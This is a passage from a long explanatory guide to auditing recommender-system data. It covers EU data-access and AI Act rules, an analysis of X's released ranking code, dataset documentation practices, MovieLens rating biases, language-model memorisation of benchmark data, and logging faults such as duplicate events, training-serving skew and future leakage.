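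Privacy law adds further duties. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's body of data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under these guidelines, a platform should present its recommender options equally, without nudging people towards the one that uses profiling. While someone uses the other option, the platform should stop collecting personal data to profile them, which an auditor can check in the log. People who reject profiling should therefore be missing from some of the data that trains personalised models, so the remaining users may be a skewed sample.

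The EDPB adds that using a recommender to show someone particular content may sometimes count as an automated "decision" under the GDPR, particularly when it can have serious consequences. Deciding which vacancies a jobseeker sees is a plausible example. If a platform identifies systemic risks, the GDPR is likely to require a data protection impact assessment, which regulators can read alongside the risk report.

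### Requesting data under Article 40

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain platform data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to the platform for public data, such as posts and their like counts. Paragraph 4 covers data the platform holds privately. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, this can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents. An auditor studying exposure needs access under paragraph 4 because public data doesn't show who saw each post.

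A national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator must vet researchers before they can get private data. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most of the large platforms, and its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, lists seven conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and the data must be necessary and proportionate to the research. These conditions exclude commercial auditors, unaffiliated journalists, and academics who only want to build a better recommender.

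The route opened in late October 2025, and progress has been slow. A team that included two participants in a pilot of the procedure applied for data from TikTok on the first day. On 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, the team learned that its application had failed five of the seven conditions. The team's account, DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), lists insufficient proof of independence and of data security among the reasons.

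Other teams were still waiting months later. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May. The next day, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained access. Regulators had still approved no applications by 16 September, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, recorded in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also described the catalogues in which platforms must list their available data as underdeveloped and superficial. This makes precise requests harder to write, because researchers have to guess what a company stores.

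Access to public data depends heavily on the platform. According to notes from March 2026 on snurb.info, Bruns's blog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply with the transparency and access rules and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

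*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) observes that neither the Act nor the detailed rules on access define "data", and argues that platforms exploit this gap by taking the word to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such datasets may protect users' privacy but also remove the individual records of what users were shown, which an audit of training data needs.

### A dataset with half the users missing

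Researchers who obtain platform data still have to check it. In September 2021 The New York Times reported that Facebook had given academics a dataset that left out about half of its users in the United States. The academics were using it to study how people saw and shared links, including misinformation. Facebook had told them that the data covered all users, but the American figures included only people who had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to infer their political leaning.

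Suppose, as an invented example, that the politically engaged half of users and the other half see equally many links, and that 8% of the links the first group sees come from unreliable sites, compared with 2% for the second group. The correct figure for all users is 5%, but a study using the dataset would report 8% because of selection bias in the data, which the company supplied for the sake of transparency.

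Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino in Italy found the problem when he compared the dataset with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published the month before, and the two did not match. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error. Giglietto's discovery depended on a second source, so an auditor should always look for an independent total, such as a published user count, to compare with the data.

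The rules for Article 40 may make such mistakes easier to find. According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a page by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, platforms must document the data they provide, including its structure and a log of changes. A note that users without an inferred political leaning were excluded would have warned the researchers in 2021, but Facebook could have written one only if its engineers had known about the exclusion.

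### The AI Act's rule on training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires good training data, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Digital Services Act has no direct requirement of this kind. Developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from, how they labeled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as they do in a recommender's feedback loop.

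Most recommenders fall outside the high-risk class. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, but not recommenders for films, music or shopping. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. The job site's recommender would therefore probably have to meet Article 10, while a video app could train on equally skewed data without breaching it.

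Even for recruitment, the duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the data-governance obligations themselves did not change. An auditor who finds unrepresentative data in a hiring recommender today can cite Article 10 as a future standard, but not as a rule the company has broken. Discrimination and privacy law already apply.

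The omnibus also makes it easier to audit how a recommender treats different ethnic groups. Such an audit requires data on users' ethnicity, which is especially sensitive under the GDPR. Orrick reports that the amendments widen the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias.

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, access to the training data of high-risk systems. Article 10 gives the public no right of access, so a researcher or jobseeker will usually have to rely on what those authorities choose to report.

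### Auditing X's code backwards

Platforms sometimes publish more than the law requires. When Twitter, now X, released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, said outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested how far the code allows this. They studied the repository as X updated it in September 2025, so their results do not cover the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Audits of source code are rare. An earlier review of 176 algorithm audits found only one, and it did not concern a recommender.

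The repository contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer therefore used a *backwards walk*, which starts from what users see:

1. List the components that X's public statements describe as live or recently changed.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of those components.
3. Check *reachability*, and set aside any code that the current timeline never calls.
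4. Trace every signal a component uses back to its source, until the source turns up in the repository or the trail leaves it.
5. Classify each component by how much an outsider can inspect, and record every place where the trail leaves the repository as a *dead end*.

The reachability check prevented some false findings. X had left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, and their files refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release doesn't define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Another setting had let posts from verified accounts reach strangers without the usual like or follow from someone in the viewer's network. An auditor who searched the code for "verified" could have reported this as a current privilege, although the 2025 timeline never runs that code.

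Bekavac and Mayer sort the components that do run into four tiers.

| Tier | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
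| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into people's feeds |

A verified user's reply, considered for the timeline of someone who doesn't follow that user, illustrates the tiers. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts for the timeline. The age rule is in the released code, so an auditor can confirm that the reply must be less than 48 hours old. A model called Navi, which runs outside that code, then predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of engagement. X adds up the predictions using undisclosed weights. It then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the post is a reply and by 0.75 again because it comes from outside the viewer's network, which leaves 0.5625 of the original score. Both factors are defaults that X can change while the system runs.

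### The 13 dead ends

The walk ended in 13 dead ends, which fall into four groups.

| Missing from the release | Dead ends | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| The Navi model, an alternative model called Phoenix, the service that scores how well posts match a user's interests, and the settings behind authors' reputation scores | 4 | How does X score a post? |
| The prompts and model behind Grok's labels, the labels' definitions, and the identifiers of its topic categories | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality"? |
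| The sources of evergreen posts, evergreen videos and the gold, gray and legacy verification badges, and the product behind the video carousel | 4 | Who or what gets special treatment, and on what grounds? |
| The 30 ranking weights in use, and the switches that turn components on or off | 2 | Which behaviour does X reward, and which parts of the code are active? |

Much can depend on one missing item, such as the ranking weights that X applies to Navi's predictions. These weights are settings, separate from the numbers a model learns in training. All 30 default to zero in the released code, which would give every post a score of zero, so the live system must use other values.

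Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07. The political scientist Solomon Messing reported, from documentation that accompanied the 2023 release, that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With that weighting, A scores 0.37 and B scores 0.85, so the order flips, as in the example of Facebook's emoji weights. The 2025 code allows 22 of the weights to take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell whether X rewards or penalises the behaviours they apply to.

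When X turns on Grok labelling, the system attaches 13 labels to every post. They include judgements such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop", which the release does not define. Some of the labels feed into filters and the ranking model. If Grok tended to label posts in a minority dialect "low quality", the fault would enter the system as input data, and an auditor reading the code would see only the label's name, which is weak evidence of what it measures. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of a list of blocked sites in files from Meta's Muse agent, which was described as a "safety blocklist" but included the BBC and the Associated Press.

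One annotation classifies a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code says that X uses it only for metrics and that it doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the code also has a logging switch, off by default, that can record how many posts of each kind a particular user received. The released code doesn't show whether X turns the switch on or what it does with the counts.

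All of this concerns what the published code could do. Bekavac and Mayer couldn't observe which parts ran, how often they ran, or how they affected users, and outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

### What X could release, and its reasons not to

Bekavac and Mayer ask for four things:

- documentation for Grok's labels, covering the prompts, training objectives and accuracy of each label;
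- the settings that the live system uses, including the 30 weights;
- a list of the pipelines that actually run;
- new versions of the code whenever the live system changes.

They acknowledge two reasons for withholding such material. Companies treat ranking logic as a trade secret, and spammers could use detailed moderation rules to evade them.

These reasons are stronger for some items than for others. A list of active pipelines would hardly help a competitor or a spammer, and it would save auditors from studying code that is no longer used. X could also publish how often Grok's spam label is wrong without publishing the prompt. The prompt is more sensitive, because a spammer could test messages against it. The weights fall in between. People who know that a reply is worth 27 likes have a reason to provoke arguments. But the 2023 documentation already included weights of this kind, so X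 can't easily argue that they must always stay secret.

Article 40 may offer a compromise for the sensitive items, because platforms can let vetted researchers work with data in a secure environment. The law doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code. They recommend using the dead ends as a list of things to request.

More disclosure would still leave gaps. A language model may label the same post differently on a second run, so auditors would need the labels X stored at the time as well as the prompt. The four items also don't include the interaction log. If X published its weights and the Navi model, an auditor might find that Navi predicts few replies to posts in Catalan. But without a record of which posts users were shown, the auditor couldn't tell whether Catalan speakers had ignored such posts or X had rarely shown them any.

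An auditor can answer some questions with much less than full disclosure. To measure how much paid verification affects ranking, Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting the model's scores for matched posts with the verification feature switched on and off. For example, switching it on might raise the average score by 10%, from 0.40 to 0.44. X could report that result without revealing its model, its weights or any user's data.

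## Reading the documentation of the data

A table of clicks or ratings can have a user, an item and an outcome in every row and still not show why those users came across those items, or who and what is missing. An auditor should look for that information in the documentation before running any tests. Most standard documentation templates cover machine learning data in general, so they omit several facts that matter for recommenders.

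### Datasheets, data cards and provenance records

A *datasheet* is a structured document stating why and how a dataset was collected, from whom, and what its known limits are. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its test results and recommended uses. They provide questions for a dataset's creators to answer about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Under composition, for example, the creators state whether the data is a sample of a larger set and whether that sample is representative. Under preprocessing, they state what they removed and whether they kept the raw data.

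A *data card* is a more concise summary for readers with different jobs and levels of expertise. *Data Cards*, by Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022), describes the format, which they developed with 12 teams at Google. Their template has 31 themes, including the original sources of the data, the rules for filtering it and the differences between versions. Each theme has questions of increasing detail. A team might first state whether the data includes sensitive attributes such as age, then whether it collected them on purpose, and finally why. Teams found the "why" questions hardest, because they had to write down things they knew but had never put into words.

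A *provenance record* lists where data came from and every change made to it. For a music service, it might start with 10 million logged events, then list a bot filter that removed 400,000 of them and a rule that removed another 900,000 by dropping users with fewer than 20 events. It would also identify the version of the code used for each step. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets to track these changes or to prove what a dataset contains. An auditor needs both documents, because the provenance record shows that 900,000 events were removed and the datasheet should explain why the engineers removed them.

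### Six questions about recommender data

The datasheet template includes a question about whether the creators observed the data directly, with "movie ratings" as an example of such data. A film site could truthfully answer yes without mentioning that its own software chose which films people rated. It could disclose this in its answer about collection procedures, but the template doesn't require it to.

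Gebru and colleagues expected such gaps and encouraged each field to adapt the questions. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) adapts them for recorded speech. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) is a template for data from online platforms, and one of its questions is whether anyone could still collect the same data under current access rules. Someone auditing a recommender needs answers to at least six more questions.

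| Question | Example of a useful answer | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which ranking system chose what users saw? | Version 12 until 3 May, then version 13 | Selection bias, because the log reflects an earlier system's choices |
| Did the service log items that users saw and ignored, and candidates it never showed? | The first, but not the second | False negatives, if engineers treat unseen items as disliked |
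| What counts as a positive? | A play of at least 30 seconds, including autoplay | A label that is a poor proxy for the goal |
| Which users and items did engineers filter out? | Users with fewer than 20 events | Selection bias against newcomers and occasional users |
| How old is the data? | January to March, with no later events | Outdated tastes and missing new items |
| Which interface was in use? | A phone app that showed one large item at a time | Clicks that reflect an item's position or size |

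Vague answers in the documentation can hide large changes to the data. Suppose a service has 31,000 ratings, with 5 each from 600 users and 70 each from 400 users. A rule that drops users with fewer than 20 ratings removes 3,000 ratings. Someone documenting this step could truthfully write that cleaning kept about 90% of the ratings, without mentioning that it removed 60% of the users.

An auditor also needs to know the dates of changes to the recommender. If plays of jazz doubled in May, an auditor who doesn't know that a new ranking system started on 3 May might conclude that listeners' tastes had changed.

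### How MovieLens gets its ratings

MovieLens is a film recommendation site run by the research team GroupLens, which released the first dataset of the site's user ratings in 1998. *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications* (Sav, Demetriou and Liem, 2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers on recommender systems and found that 33 used MovieLens data. Each row of the ratings table has a user number, a film number, a rating and a timestamp. A reader could easily take a row to mean that someone watched the film at that time and then rated it.

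That reading is wrong. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, worked out from earlier publications and their own use of the site how the rows come about. In the version that GroupLens launched in November 2014, a new user goes through three stages:

1. The user divides points among groups of films, which gives the site a rough idea of the user's tastes.
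2. The site lists films from a restricted pool of mostly well-known titles, and the user rates 15 of them.
3. The site recommends films from a much larger pool, and the user's ratings on each page influence what appears on the next. The user can choose among four recommendation algorithms.

Popularity also affects what people get to rate. The site ranks films by 0.9 × predicted preference + 0.1 × popularity over the past year, with both scaled from 0 to 1. A film with a predicted preference of 0.80 and a popularity of 0.95 scores 0.815. Another with 0.85 and 0.10 scores 0.775, so it appears lower on the page despite its higher predicted preference.

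People therefore rate films from memory, prompted by the site's lists. Someone who watched the Harry Potter films over ten years can rate them all in a minute, and the timestamps record only that minute. Fan and colleagues examined 24,812 people who rated at least 35 films, all between 2015 and 2018. About 49% finished in a single day and 86% within five days. The dataset also doesn't record which films the site listed, so a missing rating is as ambiguous as a missing click.

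All this affects what a model learns. Fan and colleagues hid the last film each person rated and measured how often a model placed it among its top ten recommendations. Three of the models they tested were sequential, like the one LinkedIn uses for its feed. They then shuffled the order of each person's ratings in the training data and kept the same film hidden.

| Sequential model | Hidden film in the top ten, original order | After shuffling | Relative fall |
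|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 10.3% | 6.0% | 42% |
| TiSASRec | 13.8% | 7.2% | 48% |
| Caser | 7.1% | 3.4% | 52% |

The order clearly contained useful information. The models more likely learned from it which films MovieLens tends to list after which others than how someone's taste develops. The order might reflect developing taste on a streaming service, but taste can hardly develop much during one evening of rating films from memory. Fan and colleagues couldn't check directly whether the models had learned the listing order, because the lists are missing from the data, but the site's design and the short rating sessions make it plausible.

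The restricted pool also has a measurable effect. When the researchers removed each person's first 15 ratings from the training data, the performance of the model that recommends the most popular films fell more than when they removed the last 15. For the other models, removing the last 15 generally did more harm. The early ratings come mostly from a list of famous films that the site shows to newcomers, so they inflate the popularity of those films and reveal less about individual taste.

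Someone who saw only the table would miss all of this and might choose TiSASRec for a streaming service because it scored best. That score partly measures how well TiSASRec imitates MovieLens's own recommender, which the streaming service doesn't use. Fan and colleagues still consider MovieLens useful for checking that a program works as its designers reported, but they don't consider a good score on it strong evidence that a model will do well elsewhere.

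Their figures don't carry over exactly to MovieLens-1M, a popular older release with about a million ratings, because its users joined in 2000 and used an earlier version of the site. An auditor would need to know how that version selected its films, so the interface belongs on the list of questions.

### How much documentation exists

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked whether the download pages of 100 popular datasets of all kinds, 25 from each of four public repositories, included certain facts. Very few pages had more than half of them.

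| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| What the rows represent | 92% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled it | 39% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

The pages were most complete on how to use the data and least complete on where it came from. That is a problem for anyone auditing a recommender, because most of the six questions concern collection and cleaning. The documentation may be somewhat better than the table suggests, since some creators describe their methods in a separate paper. It may also be worse, because Rondina and colleagues recorded whether information was present but not whether it was correct.

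Larger studies have also examined Hugging Face, one of the four repositories. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that in July 2022 only 1,925 of Hugging Face's 6,758 datasets, or 28%, had a non-empty documentation page. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang (2024) analysed 7,433 such pages. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had text in every section that the Hugging Face community suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

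Yang's study and the one by Rondina and colleagues measured different things, so Yang's 86% is compatible with the low scores that Rondina and colleagues found for popular datasets. A page can have text under every heading and still omit when the data were collected. An auditor should therefore look for particular facts and ignore claims that the documentation is "complete".

The forms that repositories provide also affect what gets documented. Rondina and colleagues found that 92% of the Hugging Face datasets and all of those from the UCI repository had links to papers or systems that used the data, but none from Kaggle or OpenML did. They attribute such differences to whether a repository has a field for the information. If a company's internal form had a field for the ranking system behind each log, its engineers would probably record that system more often.

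No law or convention requires documentation of the data behind most recommenders. *TEDI* (2025) notes that no global standard prescribes what dataset documentation must contain, and Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will cover only high-risk systems. Researchers usually say where they got their data. In the review by Sav and colleagues, 61 of the 100 papers linked to all their datasets and another 31 linked to some. But a reader who follows a link to MovieLens gets the ratings and still has to find out how the site obtained them.

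### Language models trained on undocumented data

Some recommenders use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose or rank items. Developers first *pretrain* such a model on a very large collection of text and rarely disclose what the collection contains. If it included a public dataset that researchers later use as a test, the model may have been trained on the answers.

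Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, looked for signs that language models had memorized MovieLens-1M. They showed each model a few example records, gave it the number of another film and checked whether it returned the exact title. They used the number because it is specific to the dataset, whereas a model could learn a title such as *Toy Story* from any text about films. GPT-4o returned the right title for 81% of the 3,883 films. It also reproduced the profiles of 17% of users and 9% of the interactions between users and films. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1 405B, the largest open model in the study, were 15%, 15% and 8%.

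The evidence on titles is strong, but later tests cast doubt on the figures for users and ratings. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), Colacicco, Guida and colleagues used software to search for better prompts for two small Llama models. They recovered up to 26% of the titles, compared with less than 3% in the earlier study. But they recovered less than 0.1% of the user profiles and ratings, while the earlier study had reported 11% to 13% of profiles and about 6% of interactions for the same two models.

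*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a different test, in which three models were given all of a user's interactions except the last and had to name the missing one. They succeeded for only 0.03% to 0.22% of users. The three studies set different tasks, so the newer results don't refute the older ones. But an auditor should treat the memorisation of film lists as well established and the memorisation of user histories as uncertain.

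The uncertainty matters because user histories contain the test answers. When Di Palma and colleagues tested the models as recommenders, GPT-4o's first suggestion was one of the user's hidden films for 28% of users, compared with 4% for the best conventional recommender. Within each generation, models that had memorised more also recommended better, which suggests that memorisation inflated the scores.

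However, larger models tend to be better at most things, so the pattern could have another cause. Two models of the same size in the study don't fit the explanation. Llama-3.3 70B reproduced less of the dataset than Llama-3.1 70B on all three measures, but its first suggestion was right for 23% of users, compared with 13% for the older model.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*. They gave a language model extra training on a random tenth of MovieLens-1M, then built recommenders on the original model and on the altered copy. They compared the recommenders by AUC, which is the chance that a recommender scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). With the altered copy, TALLRec's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and two other recommenders gained about 14%.

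Recalling test answers may explain only part of that gain. If the leaked tenth was spread evenly over the dataset, it contained about a tenth of the test examples. If TALLRec recalled all of those, it could misorder only pairs in which it recalled neither example, which make up 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all pairs. It originally misordered 30% of pairs, so its error would fall to 0.81 × 0.30, or about 0.24, for an AUC of 0.76. Something else must account for the rest, such as general patterns in how MovieLens users rate films.

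Extra training on unrelated data, such as music tags and news clicks, instead cut TALLRec's AUC by 26%. Leaks can also change which system looks better. On a dataset of Amazon books, BinLLM originally beat PersonPrompt by 0.82 to 0.72. After a mixture of related and unrelated data had leaked into the underlying language model, PersonPrompt won by 0.78 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues simulated these leaks with a single, fairly small model, so the effects may be larger or smaller in other models.

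Without documentation of the pretraining data, an auditor can't rule out a leak when the test data is public. A safer test uses interactions that are unpublished or took place after training ended. Companies also *fine-tune* language models on their own logs, which the models can memorise too. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes this problem as underexplored. The company collected these logs itself, so it has no excuse for not documenting them.

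### Does documentation become a formality?

Sceptics can cite what Pushkarna and colleagues saw when they watched teams fill in data cards. People tended to copy the finished card of a similar dataset, which saved time but carried over answers that were wrong for the new data. They also deleted questions they considered irrelevant and wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure. A podcast team that copied a music team's card, for example, might define a play as 30 seconds of listening even though its own app requires five minutes. An "N/A" beside the question about ranking systems could mean that the service had no ranking system or that nobody knew which one it used.

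Teams may also leave out awkward subjects. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions at two large technology companies, product teams were likely to avoid those on legal and ethical matters when these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the rest of the datasheet. Datasheets also take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk, so a busy team has reasons to write as little as possible.

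Defenders reply that writing the documentation is itself useful. Pushkarna and colleagues report that filling in the cards led some creators to ask why so many values in their data were "unknown", and to realise that their team needed to agree on what its labels meant. Pushkarna and colleagues designed the format, so their report is good evidence that a card can prompt such discoveries but weak evidence of how often it does.

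Poor documentation can also contribute to data problems that grow worse as they pass through a system. It helped set them off in 20% of 53 cases in a study by Sambasivan and colleagues, cited in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). That figure doesn't show how many of those failures a datasheet would have prevented. In interviews cited in *Right the docs* (2023), practitioners considered datasets the most important place to make their products fairer, but their teams had no process, such as documentation, to help them do it.

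Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because it would remove the occasion for reflection, while Pushkarna and colleagues think software can answer some questions, such as the size of a dataset, more accurately than people can. There is a strong case for some automation in recommenders, because a handwritten count soon becomes wrong when a log grows every hour. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that fast-changing data needs a different procedure. Software can record dates, row counts, filters and ranking versions as the data passes through, and people can then explain why they chose a 30-second threshold or dropped occasional users.

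Even a datasheet written with little care contains claims an auditor can check. If it says that engineers removed every user with fewer than 20 events, the auditor can count each user's events. If thousands of users have only three, either the filter failed or the datasheet describes a different version of the data.

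## Finding faults in how the data was recorded and processed

Even a well-documented log can contain errors. An app may lose some taps and count others twice, or engineers may attach a film's description to the wrong film. These faults differ from the gaps that arise because users or systems chose some items over others. Engineers can often repair the faults once someone finds them, but they are hard to notice because a recommender with wrong data rarely crashes and instead keeps producing plausible but somewhat worse lists.

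### Lost events, repeated events, bots and shared accounts

Suppose a service shows clips A and B 1,000 times each, and viewers tap A 100 times and B 90 times. If an old version of the app, popular with A's viewers, loses a fifth of A's taps, the log contains only 80 of them and the model ranks B first. The model also ranks B first if poor connections make phones send a fifth of B's taps twice, which raises B's count to 108.

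*USDB* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, records and processes data. Network problems strip details from events, servers resend events after a failure, and signals about long videos can arrive minutes or hours late. If engineers build the training table before a late signal arrives, a viewer who finished a two-hour film may count as a 0.

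An auditor can find duplicate events by giving each event a unique number and looking for numbers that occur twice. Lost events leave no trace in the log, so the auditor needs a second count, such as purchases in the payment system, and should compare it with the log's count by phone model and app version. To find late events, the auditor can rebuild last week's training table and count the labels that changed.

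Bots produce real events that don't reflect anyone's taste. If 50 automated accounts each play an obscure song 200 times a day, the song gains 10,000 plays a day. If the same accounts also play current hits, the model wrongly learns that people who like those hits also like the song. Accounts that play music around the clock or at exact intervals are worth checking. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide based on practice at Google, describes removing spam from a quality-ranking model's training data as standard. But a bot filter can also remove real customers, such as a café that streams music all day, so an auditor should examine a sample of the removed accounts.

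When people share an account, the log records real events but attributes some of them to the wrong person. Suppose a parent with the embedding (1, 0) and a child with the embedding (0, 1) use an account equally, and the model learns an embedding of about (0.5, 0.5) for it. For the parent alone, a documentary at (1, 0) would score 1.0 and a family film at (0.7, 0.7) would score 0.7. For the account, the documentary scores 0.5 and the family film still scores 0.7, so the parent gets family films even when watching alone. An auditor can look for shared accounts by checking whether an account's history differs sharply by device or time of day. But one person may enjoy both kinds of film, so the auditor would have to ask some households to find out how often this method is right.

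### When training and serving data differ

*Training-serving skew* is a difference between how a model performs in training and how it performs in use. A common cause is that separate programs compute the same feature for each stage. If the training program averages a user's watch time over 30 days and the live program averages it over seven, the model applies what it learned from 30-day averages to seven-day averages.

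A stale table is a related fault. Zinkevich recounts that Google Play, Google's app store, once used a table that was six months out of date, and that refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Such faults can last because the model adapts to them. If the table holds old star ratings, they predict installs less well, so training gives ratings less weight for every app, including apps whose ratings haven't changed. When training and serving both use the old table, comparing them doesn't reveal the fault, so the auditor has to check the date of the table's newest entry.

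*TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), an account of Google's machine learning platform, reports a different fault at the same store. A few features were always present in the training data but always missing from the serving logs. Engineers found the mismatch by comparing statistics from the two sources for the same day. Fixing it raised the install rate on the store's main page by 2% in an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen groups of users. This figure is stronger evidence than the one for the stale table, because Zinkevich doesn't explain how Google measured that gain. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), a later Google paper, argues that errors in input data can cancel any benefit from better training.

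Companies still run into these problems. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), by Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Pinterest, describes one case. New models for an early stage of ad ranking reduced prediction error by 20–45% in offline tests, according to daily.dev's summary, but had neutral or negative results with live users. The engineers rechecked the offline tests, raised the new model's share of traffic from about 20% to 70%, and compared timeouts, but none of this explained the difference between the offline and live results.

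The engineers then found that whole groups of features in the training logs had never reached the embeddings the live system used. These included counts of visits to advertisers' sites and data about images, according to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on engineering posts. The model had learned to rely on information it didn't have when it ran live. Live prediction error fell once the engineers supplied the missing features. Better predictions didn't always lead to better business results, because later stages of the ad system also affect which ads people see.

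A similar fault on Instagram held back new videos. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an early ranking stage for Reels, Instagram's short videos, looked up item embeddings in a store that could be hours behind the model in training. About 4% of predictions had no stored embedding. Depending on the system, a video without one could get a fixed low score and go effectively unranked. People then had little chance to click it, so the next training table contained little evidence in its favour.

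Prediction error was 5–12% higher in use than in training. Meta's engineers made training and serving use the same data store and added a fallback based on general facts such as a video's author and topic. For one prediction task the gap fell from 12.11% to 1.64%, and for reshares from 5.24% to 3.42%. Engagement with new content rose by 5–6%. The redesign fixed stale embeddings, mismatched features and missing scores together, so these results don't show how much each fault contributed.

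### Information from the future

In the first section's example of data leakage, a job looked up a list of likes a day late. Guo, Song and colleagues at Meta call this *future leakage* in *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026). This leakage raises offline scores without improving live recommendations.

Removing events dated after the request does not always remove every event the recommender could not have used. Suppose a user likes a video at 7:58 but the like reaches the server at 8:03. A recommendation made at 8:00 could not have used the like, but a filter on event times would still include it in the training row for that recommendation. ByteDance therefore records the order in which events arrived as well as when they happened. Meta saves the most recent events with each request and looks up only the older history later.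 Its engineers have checked the rebuilt histories with checksums, short codes that almost certainly change if any event changes.

Researchers can also leak future information into training when they split data for a test. The *leave-one-out* method hides each user's last event and trains the model on everything else. One user's last event may be in March while other users' records run to December, so the model is trained on data that shows what became popular over the summer before it is tested on the March event. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for examining recommender datasets, found that when Diginetica, a dataset of online shopping sessions, is split this way, leakage affects 89% of the test events. *Time to Split* (2025) explains that using a single cut-off date for all users avoids the problem.

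An auditor can measure the effect of a data leak by copying the design of *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020), which fixed a test year and added later years to the training data one at a time. A real system could not have had data from those later years, so any gain from adding it is spurious.

### A validation routine

The easiest check uses a *schema*, a list of what each column should contain. In TFX, a schema specifies which features must be present, their types, how many values each may have, which values are allowed, and the minimum share of rows that must have the feature. A watch time of −5 seconds fails the check. An unfamiliar value may be correct, though. If an app store has added a category, engineers should update the schema rather than change the data.

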